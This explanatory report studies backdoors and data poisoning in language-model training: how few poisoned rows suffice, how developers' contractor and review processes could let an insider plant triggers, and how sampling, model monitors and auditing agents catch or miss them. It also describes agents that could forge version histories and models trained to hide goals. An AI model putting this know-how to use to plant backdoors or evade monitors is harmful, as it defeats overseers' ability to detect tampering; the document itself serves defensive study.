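| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.77 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 |

As the clean data grows, $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their fraction of the dataset. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500. Two datasets with the same poisoned fraction can give very different results, as the rows at 4.8% show. $L$ measures the strength of the trait, so it doesn't translate directly into a percentage of German answers.

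### How well the model fits

Measurements inside the Qwen students support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which an instruction to speak German shifts the original model's activity, and measured the size of that shift as 736. Training a student on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted its activity in that direction by 100 for Michael and about half as much for other users, which was too little to change its answers. Training a student on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists shifted its activity in that direction by 600 for Michael, but changed it mostly in unrelated directions for other users.

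The formula also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor is strongest at an intermediate poison fraction. This held in datasets of 30,000 lists, where the backdoor was strongest at about 30% to 35% poison. However, the formula puts the peak at 50% when the clean and poisoned tasks are the same. It matches the observed peak only if $q$ is 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for prompts that differed mainly in the user's name.

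Some results contradict the formula. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data, with peak rates of 60% to 86%, although the formula implies that poisoned examples alone never work. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the misalignment rate was 70% with about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists but 26% with 150,000 of each, whereas the formula implies that more examples of both kinds always help. The formula also doesn't account for batches, so it can't explain why extra clean data sometimes weakened the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues present it as a simplified hypothesis, and it is more useful for explaining why dilution can help than for predicting how many rows an attack needs.

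### Clearing part of a dataset

Apart from the image classifier, all these results come from two small open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and from poisoned data the team constructed. Almost all the language-model runs used LoRA, and no other team seems to have replicated the effect yet. The effect is also not universal. With risky financial advice, the poisoned examples alone made Qwen3-8B misaligned, and clean data then confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, as in conditional misalignment.

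Even so, these results show that testing a suspect contractor's data on its own can miss a backdoor. Suppose a developer distrusts one contractor and fine-tunes a test model on only that contractor's 5,000 rows. In the German experiment, the test model would have passed even if the developer had guessed the trigger and asked questions as Michael. The same rows would then have produced a backdoor when mixed with 100,000 clean rows from other contractors. A better test would compare a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on the mixture without the suspect rows. This takes more compute, and the developer still has to guess which prompts would reveal a difference.

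Clarke and colleagues point out that the effect could also arise without an attacker. A developer might train one model on the outputs of several specialist models, one of which has an unwanted trait. That specialist's subject could then act as the trigger, because the other specialists' outputs lack the trait. They suggest removing or standardising anything that marks where a row came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing the sources. Nobody has tested whether this works, and it could not remove a trigger that is part of the subject matter.

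## How developers build, review and guard these datasets

To retrain a model without a suspect contractor's rows, a developer has to know which rows came from that contractor and who could have edited them since. Developers published a fair amount about how they built the datasets for their early assistants, but have published much less about the datasets for recent ones.

### Forty contractors

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI described the data it used to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 meant to follow instructions. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. They also ranked models' answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the contractors wrote the rest.

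OpenAI's contractors had to pass a screening test. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed about six model families, the test mainly measured how closely applicants agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. OpenAI also removed near-duplicate prompts, filtered out personal information and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer.

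If the contractors shared the work evenly, each wrote about 325 SFT answers. That is more than three times the number of poisoned examples that most of the SFT experiments needed for a simple backdoor. OpenAI also trained on the SFT data 16 times, while Souly and colleagues trained on theirs once, so a planted answer would probably have had more effect than in their experiments.

Ranking gave each contractor even more influence. A contractor ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair among them. With $K$ answers, the number of pairs is

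$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

which ranges from 6 to 36. Reversing one ranking would therefore reverse up to 36 labels, although they would all concern the same prompt and so teach the model less than 36 separate prompts would.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If a typical contractor reversed one label in twenty, their agreement rate would fall to about 70%, which a manager could easily attribute to differences in taste.

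### Writing the prompt and picking the winner

Contractors who only rank replies cannot add a trigger, but some developers have let annotators do more. Chalkidis reports that the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset wrote their own messages to a model, chose between two replies, and could edit a reply. Anthropic picked the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or label quality, so a few people may have supplied a large share of the data.

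Meta's annotators for Llama 2 also wrote each prompt before choosing between two answers. For Llama 3, annotators could edit the answer they preferred, and the edited version then ranked above both originals. A dishonest annotator in any of these jobs could have put a trigger in the prompt and chosen the matching label.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way for *Llama 2* (2023). For the safety data, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe, and Meta left out any pair in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe. If the safety marks were honest, this rule would have removed many of the flipped pairs in an attack like Rando and Tramèr's. But the annotator supplied both the mark and the preference, so the rule would do more to stop someone who could change only the preference label than to stop a dishonest annotator. The rule also did not apply to the 82%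 of safety pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a scale of four grades, and the grade changed how strongly the pair trained the reward model. Meta's loss for each pair was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator saw a clearer winner. Training on the pair pushes the scores apart with a strength of $1 - \sigma(\Delta - m)$. Suppose a reward model already scores a planted answer 2 points higher than the correct one. The strength for another flipped pair is then 0.12 with no margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3, a value chosen here for illustration.

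An annotator could therefore increase the effect of each flip by marking the planted answer as significantly better, but that would also make the flip easier to find. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' choices on 94.3% of the safety pairs marked "significantly better", but on only 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. A reviewer who read only the strongly marked pairs where the model's choice differed from the annotator's would have fairly few to check. This assumes that the reward model has not learned from the poisoned pairs.

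Just over half of the comparisons Meta assembled came from public datasets. They included 43,966 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which most of the preference-poisoning experiments also used. Meta used all of those pairs to train its safety reward model. Someone who had tampered with the public dataset before Meta downloaded it could have affected that model without ever having worked at Meta.

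### What Meta's reviewers looked for

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Meta left out millions of examples from outside sources and used vendors' annotators to write new ones, stopping at 27,540. Staff then compared by hand 180 of the annotators' answers, about 0.7% of the total, with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often as good. Meta concluded that it should put more of its annotation effort into preference data.

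Besides this small comparison, Meta ran a much larger review, which an appendix to *Llama 2* describes. Content managers read the annotations and approved the ones that Meta would train on. An approved answer had to fit the conversation, follow the prompt, contain no writing errors, and avoid crime, danger, abuse and sexually explicit content. Chalkidis takes this review to cover only the SFT data, and the criteria are consistent with that reading.

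Meta therefore seems to have had somebody read every SFT row it used. This review should catch openly harmful answers, and would probably catch a German answer to an English question. It would be much less likely to catch subtly insecure code or lists of old bird names, which could meet all of these criteria.

The reviewers could also correct small faults and then approve the row themselves. This saves time, but it lets a dishonest reviewer change a row and approve the change, unless someone else checks the corrected version.

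### Random rechecks

*Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a more regular review routine for a dataset that trains guardrail models, which screen what people ask an assistant and what it answers. Three annotators sorted each prompt into safety categories. Two or three times a week, the project's leads randomly picked at least 15 of every 100 finished items, and often 20 or 30, and judged them again. They sent corrections to the annotators with short explanations.

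The leads' rechecks come closer than the other reviews to a check for dishonesty, because annotators couldn't choose which of their rows the leads would see. Annotators also had to avoid looking at one another's answers, which made it harder to copy an honest colleague on the ordinary rows and differ on a few. But the rechecks were meant to teach annotators the guidelines. Annotators also had at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels, and the leads may not have seen changes to rows they had already rechecked.

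The next table compares the checks. The figures for InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Aegis2.0 come from the works already named, and those for Anthropic and Llama 3 come from Chalkidis.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote it | Who or what checked it | Purpose of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SFT (2022) | About 13,000 prompts | Customers and contractors wrote prompts; contractors wrote answers | OpenAI screened contractors and filtered prompts | Good judgement, privacy, variety |
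| InstructGPT, rankings (2022) | About 33,000 prompts | Models wrote answers; contractors ranked them | OpenAI measured agreement between contractors | Consistency |
| Anthropic, preferences (2022) | About 160,000 pairs | Crowdworkers wrote prompts and chose between models' replies | Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences | Clear labels |
| Llama 2, SFT (2023) | 27,540 examples | Vendors' annotators | Content managers approved rows; staff compared 180 with model output | Writing quality, safety rules |
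| Llama 2, preferences (2023) | 1,418,091 pairs | Annotators wrote prompts and chose between models' answers | Meta dropped pairs that preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one | Consistency with safety rules |
| Llama 3 (2024) | No figure in the survey | Mostly models | Meta removed near-duplicates and weak or easy examples | Quality, difficulty, variety |
| Aegis2.0 (2025) | Batches of 2,000 to 4,000 prompts | Annotators assigned categories | Leads rechecked at least 15% at random | Correct categories |

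Catching sabotage was not the stated purpose of any of these checks. Quality checks mostly catch careless mistakes, and a developer can tolerate a few of those. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly trained on more than 400 wrong solutions and still got a better model. A check for sabotage has to catch a few dozen rows that all teach the same thing. It also has to cover the reviewers and any edits made after the review.

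### What recent documentation leaves out

Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, up to 2025 releases such as GPT-5, Claude 4 and Llama 4. The questions covered who chose the goals, how developers hired and trained annotators, how much preference data they collected and how they filtered it. Most answers came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Later reports and system cards focus on benchmark results and new abilities.

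For Gemini, Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found no figure for the amount of human preference data and no description of how the developer filtered it. OpenAI gave no new figures for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms manage the workers who compare answers and test the models for weaknesses, but they don't give the number of comparisons. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions vendors and synthetic data, and states that Meta uses language models to help select good prompts and answers.

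Anthropic's 2022 dataset was also the only preference data the six projects had published. Open developers publish more of their data. OLMo 2's SFT dataset, for example, is public, so anyone can search it for suspicious patterns. Chalkidis left out OLMo, DeepSeek, Mistral and Kimi, so the survey probably understates how open the field is.

Some secrecy is reasonable because it makes filters harder to evade. But outsiders then can't tell whether a developer guards its data carefully or hardly checks it.

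A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog broadly describes how the company trains Claude to behave well. The data includes synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution (the written principles for its behaviour), answers to difficult questions for supervised fine-tuning, and varied tasks for reinforcement learning. All three made Claude less likely to misbehave in tests that tempted it to. The researchers got surprisingly consistent gains from repeatedly improving the example answers. Frequent edits of this kind would make an insider's changes harder to notice.

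### Faults that were probably nobody's plan

The business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest shows that ordinary-looking data can pass a leading developer's checks and still change a model's character, though the case is not evidence of tampering.

While working on Llama 2, Meta's researchers noticed that models could perform very differently depending on which vendor had supplied the annotations. If honest vendors can have that much effect, a developer that sees a model change after adding one vendor's data can't infer sabotage from the change alone.

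*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour could come from a secret loyalty, an instruction given to the model when it runs, or an unintended effect of training. To find out which, an investigator would need the model's instructions and a record of its training data.

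### Forethought's three levels

Forethought's note of January 2026 sorts developers' defences into three levels, Plans A, B and C. Under Plan C, the lowest, a company audits its finished models for bad behaviour. Under Plan B, it also stops anyone from secretly swapping a widely used model for another or changing the model's standing instructions. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data.

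The note's author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. If so, poisoning data may not be the easiest attack. An insider could openly fine-tune a disloyal model on their own and then replace the approved model with it, which dataset review would not prevent.

This is a suspicion in a rough research note, and the author gives no evidence for it. Fabien Roger, who works at Anthropic, commented on the note, but that doesn't mean he agreed with this point. The May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses a similar doubt about whether companies have the monitoring, logging and security they would need, also without direct evidence.

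There is better evidence that at least one company audits its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company openly and mixed them with two harmless models. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two. But catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger would be harder to detect than open sabotage.

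Forethought's author expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run against an attacker who can choose any password as the trigger. Under Plan A, a developer can filter the recorded data before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd. Shen and colleagues' trigger search and tests for conditional misalignment depend on having the original data, which the record would also supply.

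The author thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI systems could do much of the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, the author considers Plan B the most likely. The author therefore gives about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and only 5% to Plan C, where machine-learning research can't do much.

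### Who may read and who may write

Bowers and colleagues suggest that companies restrict internal access to the data that trains their safety classifiers. This would reduce the number of people who could poison the data, but also the number who could notice that something was wrong with it.

The October 2025 essay *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* recommends that many employees be able to read a model's constitution, which can shape thousands of synthetic rows, but that only the alignment team be able to change it. Each change should also need several people's approval. A developer could apply the same rule to datasets, though wide read access is harder to justify there because an insider who can read a whole preference dataset can find the most efficient pairs to flip. An insider with only read access would still need someone else to make the changes.

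The essay argues that an attacker is unlikely to plant a secret loyalty through the crowdworkers who rank answers. The attack would take a lot of labour, the workers are anonymous and so hard to target, and bribing them would leave a paper trail. This argument seems reasonable for a sophisticated loyalty but is weaker for a simple backdoor, since a single average InstructGPT contractor would have ranked answers to about 825 prompts, more than some of the preference attacks needed.

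Keeping workers anonymous protects them from bribes and threats, and the essay recommends it. The developer should still give each worker a permanent identifier and store it with every row. Otherwise it can't remove one worker's rows later and retrain the model without them.

### Approving changes

Having a second person approve changes works best when that person can see exactly what changed. In the Michael example, a reviewer who gets only the finished dataset has to search all 50,000 rows. If the developer keeps a version history, as programmers do for code, the reviewer can read just the 100 altered rows, and the pattern will be obvious.

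This advantage disappears if the insider poisons the first version of the dataset or if a program regenerates the whole dataset, because every row is then new. For synthetic data, a reviewer would do better to start with the much shorter list of what produced the rows: the script, the instructions given to the model, and the model itself. Bowers and colleagues mention automated review of a whole dataset and review within version control as possible defences, but did not test either.

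*Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* also recommends that independent teams approve any new model before it becomes the main one inside the company, with a permanent record of who approved what and regular audits of past decisions. Independence matters because people who report to the same executive may find it hard to refuse. The rule would be more convincing if the executive could not waive it.

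### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

An insider who can edit the version history can hide a change after making it. A common way to prevent this is to give each entry in the history a cryptographic fingerprint that also depends on the entry before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ records the $i$th change to the dataset and who made it, and $h_i$ is its fingerprint. The function $H$ turns any amount of data into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a different input that gives the same string. If someone rewrites the 40th change, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A colleague who has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the alteration without storing the dataset. The copies have to be kept where the people who edit the data can't reach them.

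Fingerprints would also clear up innocent confusion, such as the 240-row discrepancy in OLMo 2's SFT data. If the developers had published a fingerprint of the file they trained on, anyone could check whether the released file was the same.

A secure record doesn't show whether a row is harmful. If a contractor enters a poisoned row in the normal way, the record will preserve it unchanged. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* points out that full training logs wouldn't expose subliminal learning either. The record would be more useful if it named the exact model that generated each row, because an auditor could then test that model for unusual traits.

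Records can also discourage an attack. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a developer has to catch each attacker only once, since it can then dismiss them and retrain the model. This depends on tracing the poisoned rows to whoever planted them, and it works less well against a state, which can recruit someone else.

The October 2025 essay's author thinks that most of these security measures need little new research but would take considerable engineering work and slow employees down. To the author, data filtering and model audits seem much harder to get right.

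### When models prepare the data

Models now do many of the jobs that InstructGPT's contractors did. Chalkidis quotes Meta as saying that most of Llama 3's training data was "model-generated" by successively stronger models. For Llama 4, other models also helped choose the training examples. In one stage of Qwen 2's training, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers to create the preference pairs for DPO. A poisoned reward model could therefore produce mislabelled pairs that no person had handled.

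Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones, according to Treutlein and colleagues. An agent doing this work needs permission to read and write files, and may get the same permissions as the employee who runs it. Anyone who can change the agent's instructions can then use it to change the data.

Agents also weaken the rule that two parties must approve a change. Two copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, so one copy's review of another's rows is not much of an independent check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from different companies check one another, because a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. For training data, this would mean sending a competitor some of the company's most valuable text, unless the company could run the competitor's model on its own computers.

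*Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* lists the abilities an agent would need to plant a loyalty in its successor, including altering datasets subtly, inventing test results and forging the version history. The author treated these as future abilities and used a system built in 2031 as an illustration. Developers can act on this list without predicting the date, by letting agents propose changes to a dataset but not approve them or edit the history. The author would also keep agents from seeing how the company's monitors and audits work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends reading the messages that employees send to agents, but this would help only when a person directs the attack.

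Forethought's author thinks data that a company generates partway through training deserves extra caution. Someone with access to the half-trained model could tailor harmless-looking rows to it, much as subliminal learning depends on a shared starting model. The author suggests adding such data only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin. A developer that generates most of its rows during training would have to track and vet the origin of most of its dataset.

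## How well dataset review would catch a rare trigger

Version histories and restricted access help a developer trace a change, but someone still has to notice that a row is bad. The simplest check is to read some rows at random, and it is easy to calculate how often that would find a bad one.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose an insider has poisoned $k$ of the $N$ rows in a dataset, and a reviewer reads $n$ rows picked at random. Each poisoned row has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the reviewer sees none of them is about

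$$P(\text{miss all}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k \approx e^{-nk/N}$$

The last step is accurate only when the sample is a small share of the dataset.

Bowers and colleagues backdoored a classifier with 32 poisoned examples in a training set of about 33,000. A reviewer who read 200 of those rows at random would miss all the poisoned ones 82% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 2,950 rows, which takes 49 hours at a minute a row. (The exponential approximation gives 3,090, which is slightly high because the sample is 9% of the dataset.) If the same 32 examples were in a dataset of 1,000 rows, a sample of 200 would almost always include at least one.

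The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The 50,000 row is the Michael example, and 939,344 is the size of OLMo 2's SFT dataset.

| Dataset size | Poisoned rows | Chance that 200 random rows include none | Rows to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | Below 0.1% | About 90 |
| 8,000 | 32 | 44% | About 710 |
| 33,000 | 32 | 82% | About 2,950 |
| 33,000 | 256 | 21% | About 380 |
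| 50,000 | 100 | 67% | About 1,470 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 90% | About 5,800 |
| 939,344 | 100 | 98% | About 27,700 |

For a given number of poisoned rows, a reviewer's chance of seeing one depends on the share of the dataset they read. With 32 poisoned rows, the reviewer has to read about 9% of the dataset, whatever its size, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That share falls to 3% with 100 poisoned rows and rises to 26% with 10. In the SFT experiments, the number of poisoned rows an insider needed hardly rose as the dataset grew. A larger dataset therefore gives the reviewer proportionally more to read without requiring much more work from the insider.

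This is why reviewing a fixed percentage of rows is better than reviewing a fixed number. The leads on Aegis2.0 rechecked at least 15% of finished items. A random 15% sample would miss all 32 poisoned rows only about 0.6% of the time.

A more precise trigger takes more poisoned examples to install, which gives a reviewer more to find. Bowers and colleagues needed 256 poisoned examples to install the backdoor reliably, instead of 32, when they trained the classifier to ignore phrases that resembled the trigger. With 256 in the dataset, a reviewer would need to read only about 380 rows for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned example.

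### Seeing a row and recognising it

A reviewer can read a poisoned row and think nothing of it. If the reviewer recognises each one with probability $r$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{catch none}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{rn}{N}\right)^k$$

With $r$ at 50%, a reviewer who reads 200 of the 33,000 rows misses every poisoned row 91% of the time, and would have to read about 5,900 rows for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The 50% is an assumption, since none of the works described here measured how often people recognise poisoned rows. It is probably too low for a dangerous request labelled harmless, and too high for subtly insecure code.

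Some poisoned rows look like ordinary mistakes until the reviewer sees a second one. For example, a single German answer to a user called Michael could come from an annotator who had the wrong window open. If the reviewer has to see two such rows before suspecting anything, a random sample of 200 rows from the classifier's training set has only a 1.6% chance of including at least two. The reviewer would need to read about 4,600 rows for a 95% chance.

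The rarity of a trigger may itself make reviewers less careful. Psychologists have studied this effect with pictures, which are at best an analogy for training data. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that people looking for a tool among other objects missed it about 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and about 30% of the time when only 1 in 100 did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up on each image sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect mostly went away when people could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty responses rather than failures to see the target.

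Reading a row of text is a different task from scanning a picture, and a dataset reviewer might be more patient than a volunteer in a laboratory. But the volunteers had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for, and the poisoned rows in the classifier example are about ten times rarer than the rarest tools.

Airports keep their screeners alert by inserting images of fictional weapons among the real X-rays. A developer could similarly add known bad rows to each reviewer's batch. This would also measure the recognition rate, which is otherwise a guess. The developer would have to remove the added rows before training.

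### Reading every row with a model

A language model used as a dataset monitor can read all 33,000 rows, so the review doesn't depend on a sample. If it flags 90% of the poisoned rows (its recall) and 1% of the clean ones (its false alarm rate), it will flag about 29 of the 32 poisoned rows and about 330 of the 32,968 clean ones. Only about one in 12 of those 359 flags will be correct.

One poisoned row in every 12 flagged is good enough if a person reads the flagged rows. Someone who reads 50 flagged rows, picked at random, has about a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one, compared with 5% if the 50 are picked from the whole dataset. Reading all 359 flagged rows would take about six hours.

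The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. In *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisoned image-caption pairs removed 5% of the examples in a clean dataset. At that rate, a monitor for the classifier's training set would flag about 1,650 clean rows, and only one flag in 58 would be correct.

A developer could also delete every flagged row without reading it. With a 1% false alarm rate, this removes 330 clean rows, which most developers could spare, and leaves about three poisoned ones. None of the SFT experiments installed a backdoor with so few. To have 32 left after the filter, the insider would have to plant about 320, which would be much easier to notice. But nobody would learn there was an attack, so the insider would keep their access and could try again.

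### Why mistakes come in groups

These calculations treat each row as an independent chance to catch the insider. If that were right, a monitor with 90% recall would miss all 32 poisoned rows only once in $10^{32}$ attempts, and no monitor is that reliable. The poisoned rows in one attack usually share a trigger and a type of answer, so a monitor that misses one of them will probably miss the others.

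Suppose instead that the monitor always detects nine out of ten kinds of poison and never detects the tenth. Its average recall is still 90%, but it misses one attack in ten completely. An insider who knows which monitor the developer uses may be able to choose the tenth kind, so the monitor could miss more than one attack in ten.

A recognition rate of 50% among human reviewers could mean that half of them would spot the pattern whenever they saw it and the other half never would. A single reviewer who read the whole dataset would then still have a 50% chance of missing it. Adding a second reviewer would cut that chance to 25% if the two had unrelated blind spots, but a second pass by the same language model might hardly help.

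Testing a monitor on 1,000 poisoned rows from one attack shows very little about how well it would catch any other attack. A developer would learn more by testing it on 20 rows from each of 50 attacks and reporting the share of attacks it missed entirely.

False alarms come in groups too. *TraceGuard*'s filter ranks each example on six features. On one clean dataset, it removed 43% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three features, compared with 5% of all examples, although this pattern did not hold everywhere. A monitor for text might similarly keep flagging a legitimate batch of medical or security questions. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred of those flags could easily dismiss a poisoned row on the same subject. A developer who deletes flagged rows automatically could remove most of what the model would have learned about that subject.

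A filter can even flag ordinary examples more often than adversarial ones. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, mixed 10 adversarial examples with 990 from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary questions and answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flags about 11% of HelpSteer, including a harmless passage about death, but it flagged none of the 10 adversarial examples.

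Shared patterns also help the reviewer, because one confirmed poisoned row is usually enough to find the others. The reviewer can search the dataset for rows with the same pattern and trace who supplied them.

### A monitor tested on a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested a dataset monitor on the data that gave their models a secret loyalty. The monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture of poisoned and ordinary chat. It was asked to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, and to explain briefly. The prompt did not mention loyalties, triggers or poisoning.

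| Poison fraction | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 to 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The other two top-rated conversations in the last mixture were real chats with explicit content. Lamerton and Roger argue that a person would have to read only a handful of flagged conversations to find a poisoned one, and that one should be enough to start an investigation. The poisoned conversations gave practical guidance on political violence, which nobody could explain away as careless annotation.

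The test was easier than the classifier example because the harm was plain to any reader and the poison fractions were 32 to 129 times higher. If the monitor had read 100 random rows from the classifier's training set, there would have been a 91% chance that none were poisoned.

The results allow a rough estimate for a rarer attack. Over the three mixtures, the monitor gave its top rating to 9 of about 22 poisoned conversations (about 41%) and 6 of about 278 clean ones (about 2%). At those rates, a monitor that read all 33,000 rows would flag about 13 of the 32 poisoned rows and 710 clean ones, so one flag in 55 would be correct. A person could still review the flagged rows in 12 hours. But with samples this small, the true rates could be very different. Lamerton and Roger do not report how many poisoned conversations were in each sample, and some of those may have been refusals that taught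 the model when not to act, which a monitor would be right not to flag.

A developer could probably do better with a more specific prompt and a stronger model. The right prompt also depends on the dataset. A safety classifier needs dangerous requests in its training data, so a monitor that looks for concerning content would flag thousands of legitimate rows. Asking the monitor whether each label is correct would work better.

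### Auditing a model without its data

Lamerton and Roger's audits of the finished models were much less successful. Their fixed prompts revealed nothing without the politician's name, even when the auditor knew which kind of user would set off the behaviour.

Another test used Petri, an automated agent that holds conversations with a model and scores the results. Its scores for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were about the same as for untrained models until the agent was told both the politician and the condition. With both, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations because it was bad at refusing. In the models whose training data had been mostly ordinary chat, the loyalty appeared in 3 of 300 conversations.

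An auditor could try every combination of principal and condition. Testing 25 likely principals under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 10,000 conversations. A developer could run that many, but the search only works if the right pair is on the list.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent can find hidden behaviours in general when it can't see the training data. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by training in each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, with four combinations of training methods. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

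The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Access to the target's internal activity usually helped less, and one method that tried to push the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

The auditing agent achieved these rates under favourable conditions. Every model had something to find, so the agent could not raise a false alarm. Some behaviours also appeared in ordinary conversation, such as a concern for animal welfare, which the agent identified in 60 of 64 runs. A behaviour that appears only with a rare trigger would be harder to find.

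The training method also mattered. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from 3,000 example conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, but improved only modestly on those trained on conversations. An insider who poisons an SFT dataset is training the model on examples, so the lower rates are more relevant.

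### Giving the auditor the data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to keep this goal secret, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is weak evidence that access to the data made the difference, because only one team went without it and that team also lacked the weights.

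Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, repeated the game with an AI agent in place of the teams. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to settle on an early idea and stop looking. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The two most useful kinds of tool were those for searching the training data by meaning and those for reading the model's internal activity. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

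Searching by meaning probably worked well in this game because the training data included documents that described the behaviour. Poisoned SFT rows usually show a behaviour without describing it, so the searcher would need some idea of what to look for.

Egler and colleagues tested agents on a problem closer to dataset review. A customer uploads a dataset to fine-tune a model, and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 rates how risky the result is. The agent can read the dataset and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The team ran 20 separate audits on each of 8 adversarial and 5 benign datasets. The table shows how many audits of the adversarial datasets scored above the risk threshold for a detection, which was set so that about 1% of the benign audits also passed it.

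| What the agent could do | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Read rows of the dataset | 23.1% |
| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, with ten audits and a final one that reviewed them | 50.7% |
| Use all the tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% |

Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models alone. Most of the attacks appeared only in response to a certain kind of prompt, which the agent could identify from the dataset. In several audits, the agent noticed a trigger in the data, tried it on the model and described the backdoor correctly.

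This did not work on the dataset with 10 adversarial rows in 1,000. The agent could open only one row at a time, and its audits lasted around 20 steps. Even if it spent all 20 steps reading random rows, it would miss all 10 adversarial rows about 82% of the time, the same rate as for the human reviewer who reads 200 of 33,000. The agent began to catch this attack when it could also use a tool that had a cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the whole dataset in blocks of 100 rows and copy out anything suspicious.

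The false alarm rate in the table is uncertain. There were only 100 audits of benign datasets for each set of tools, so a rate of 1% is one false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%. Those audits also covered only five datasets. The agent often gave high scores to a dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook its contents for false medical information. Some of its other alarms were reasonable, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

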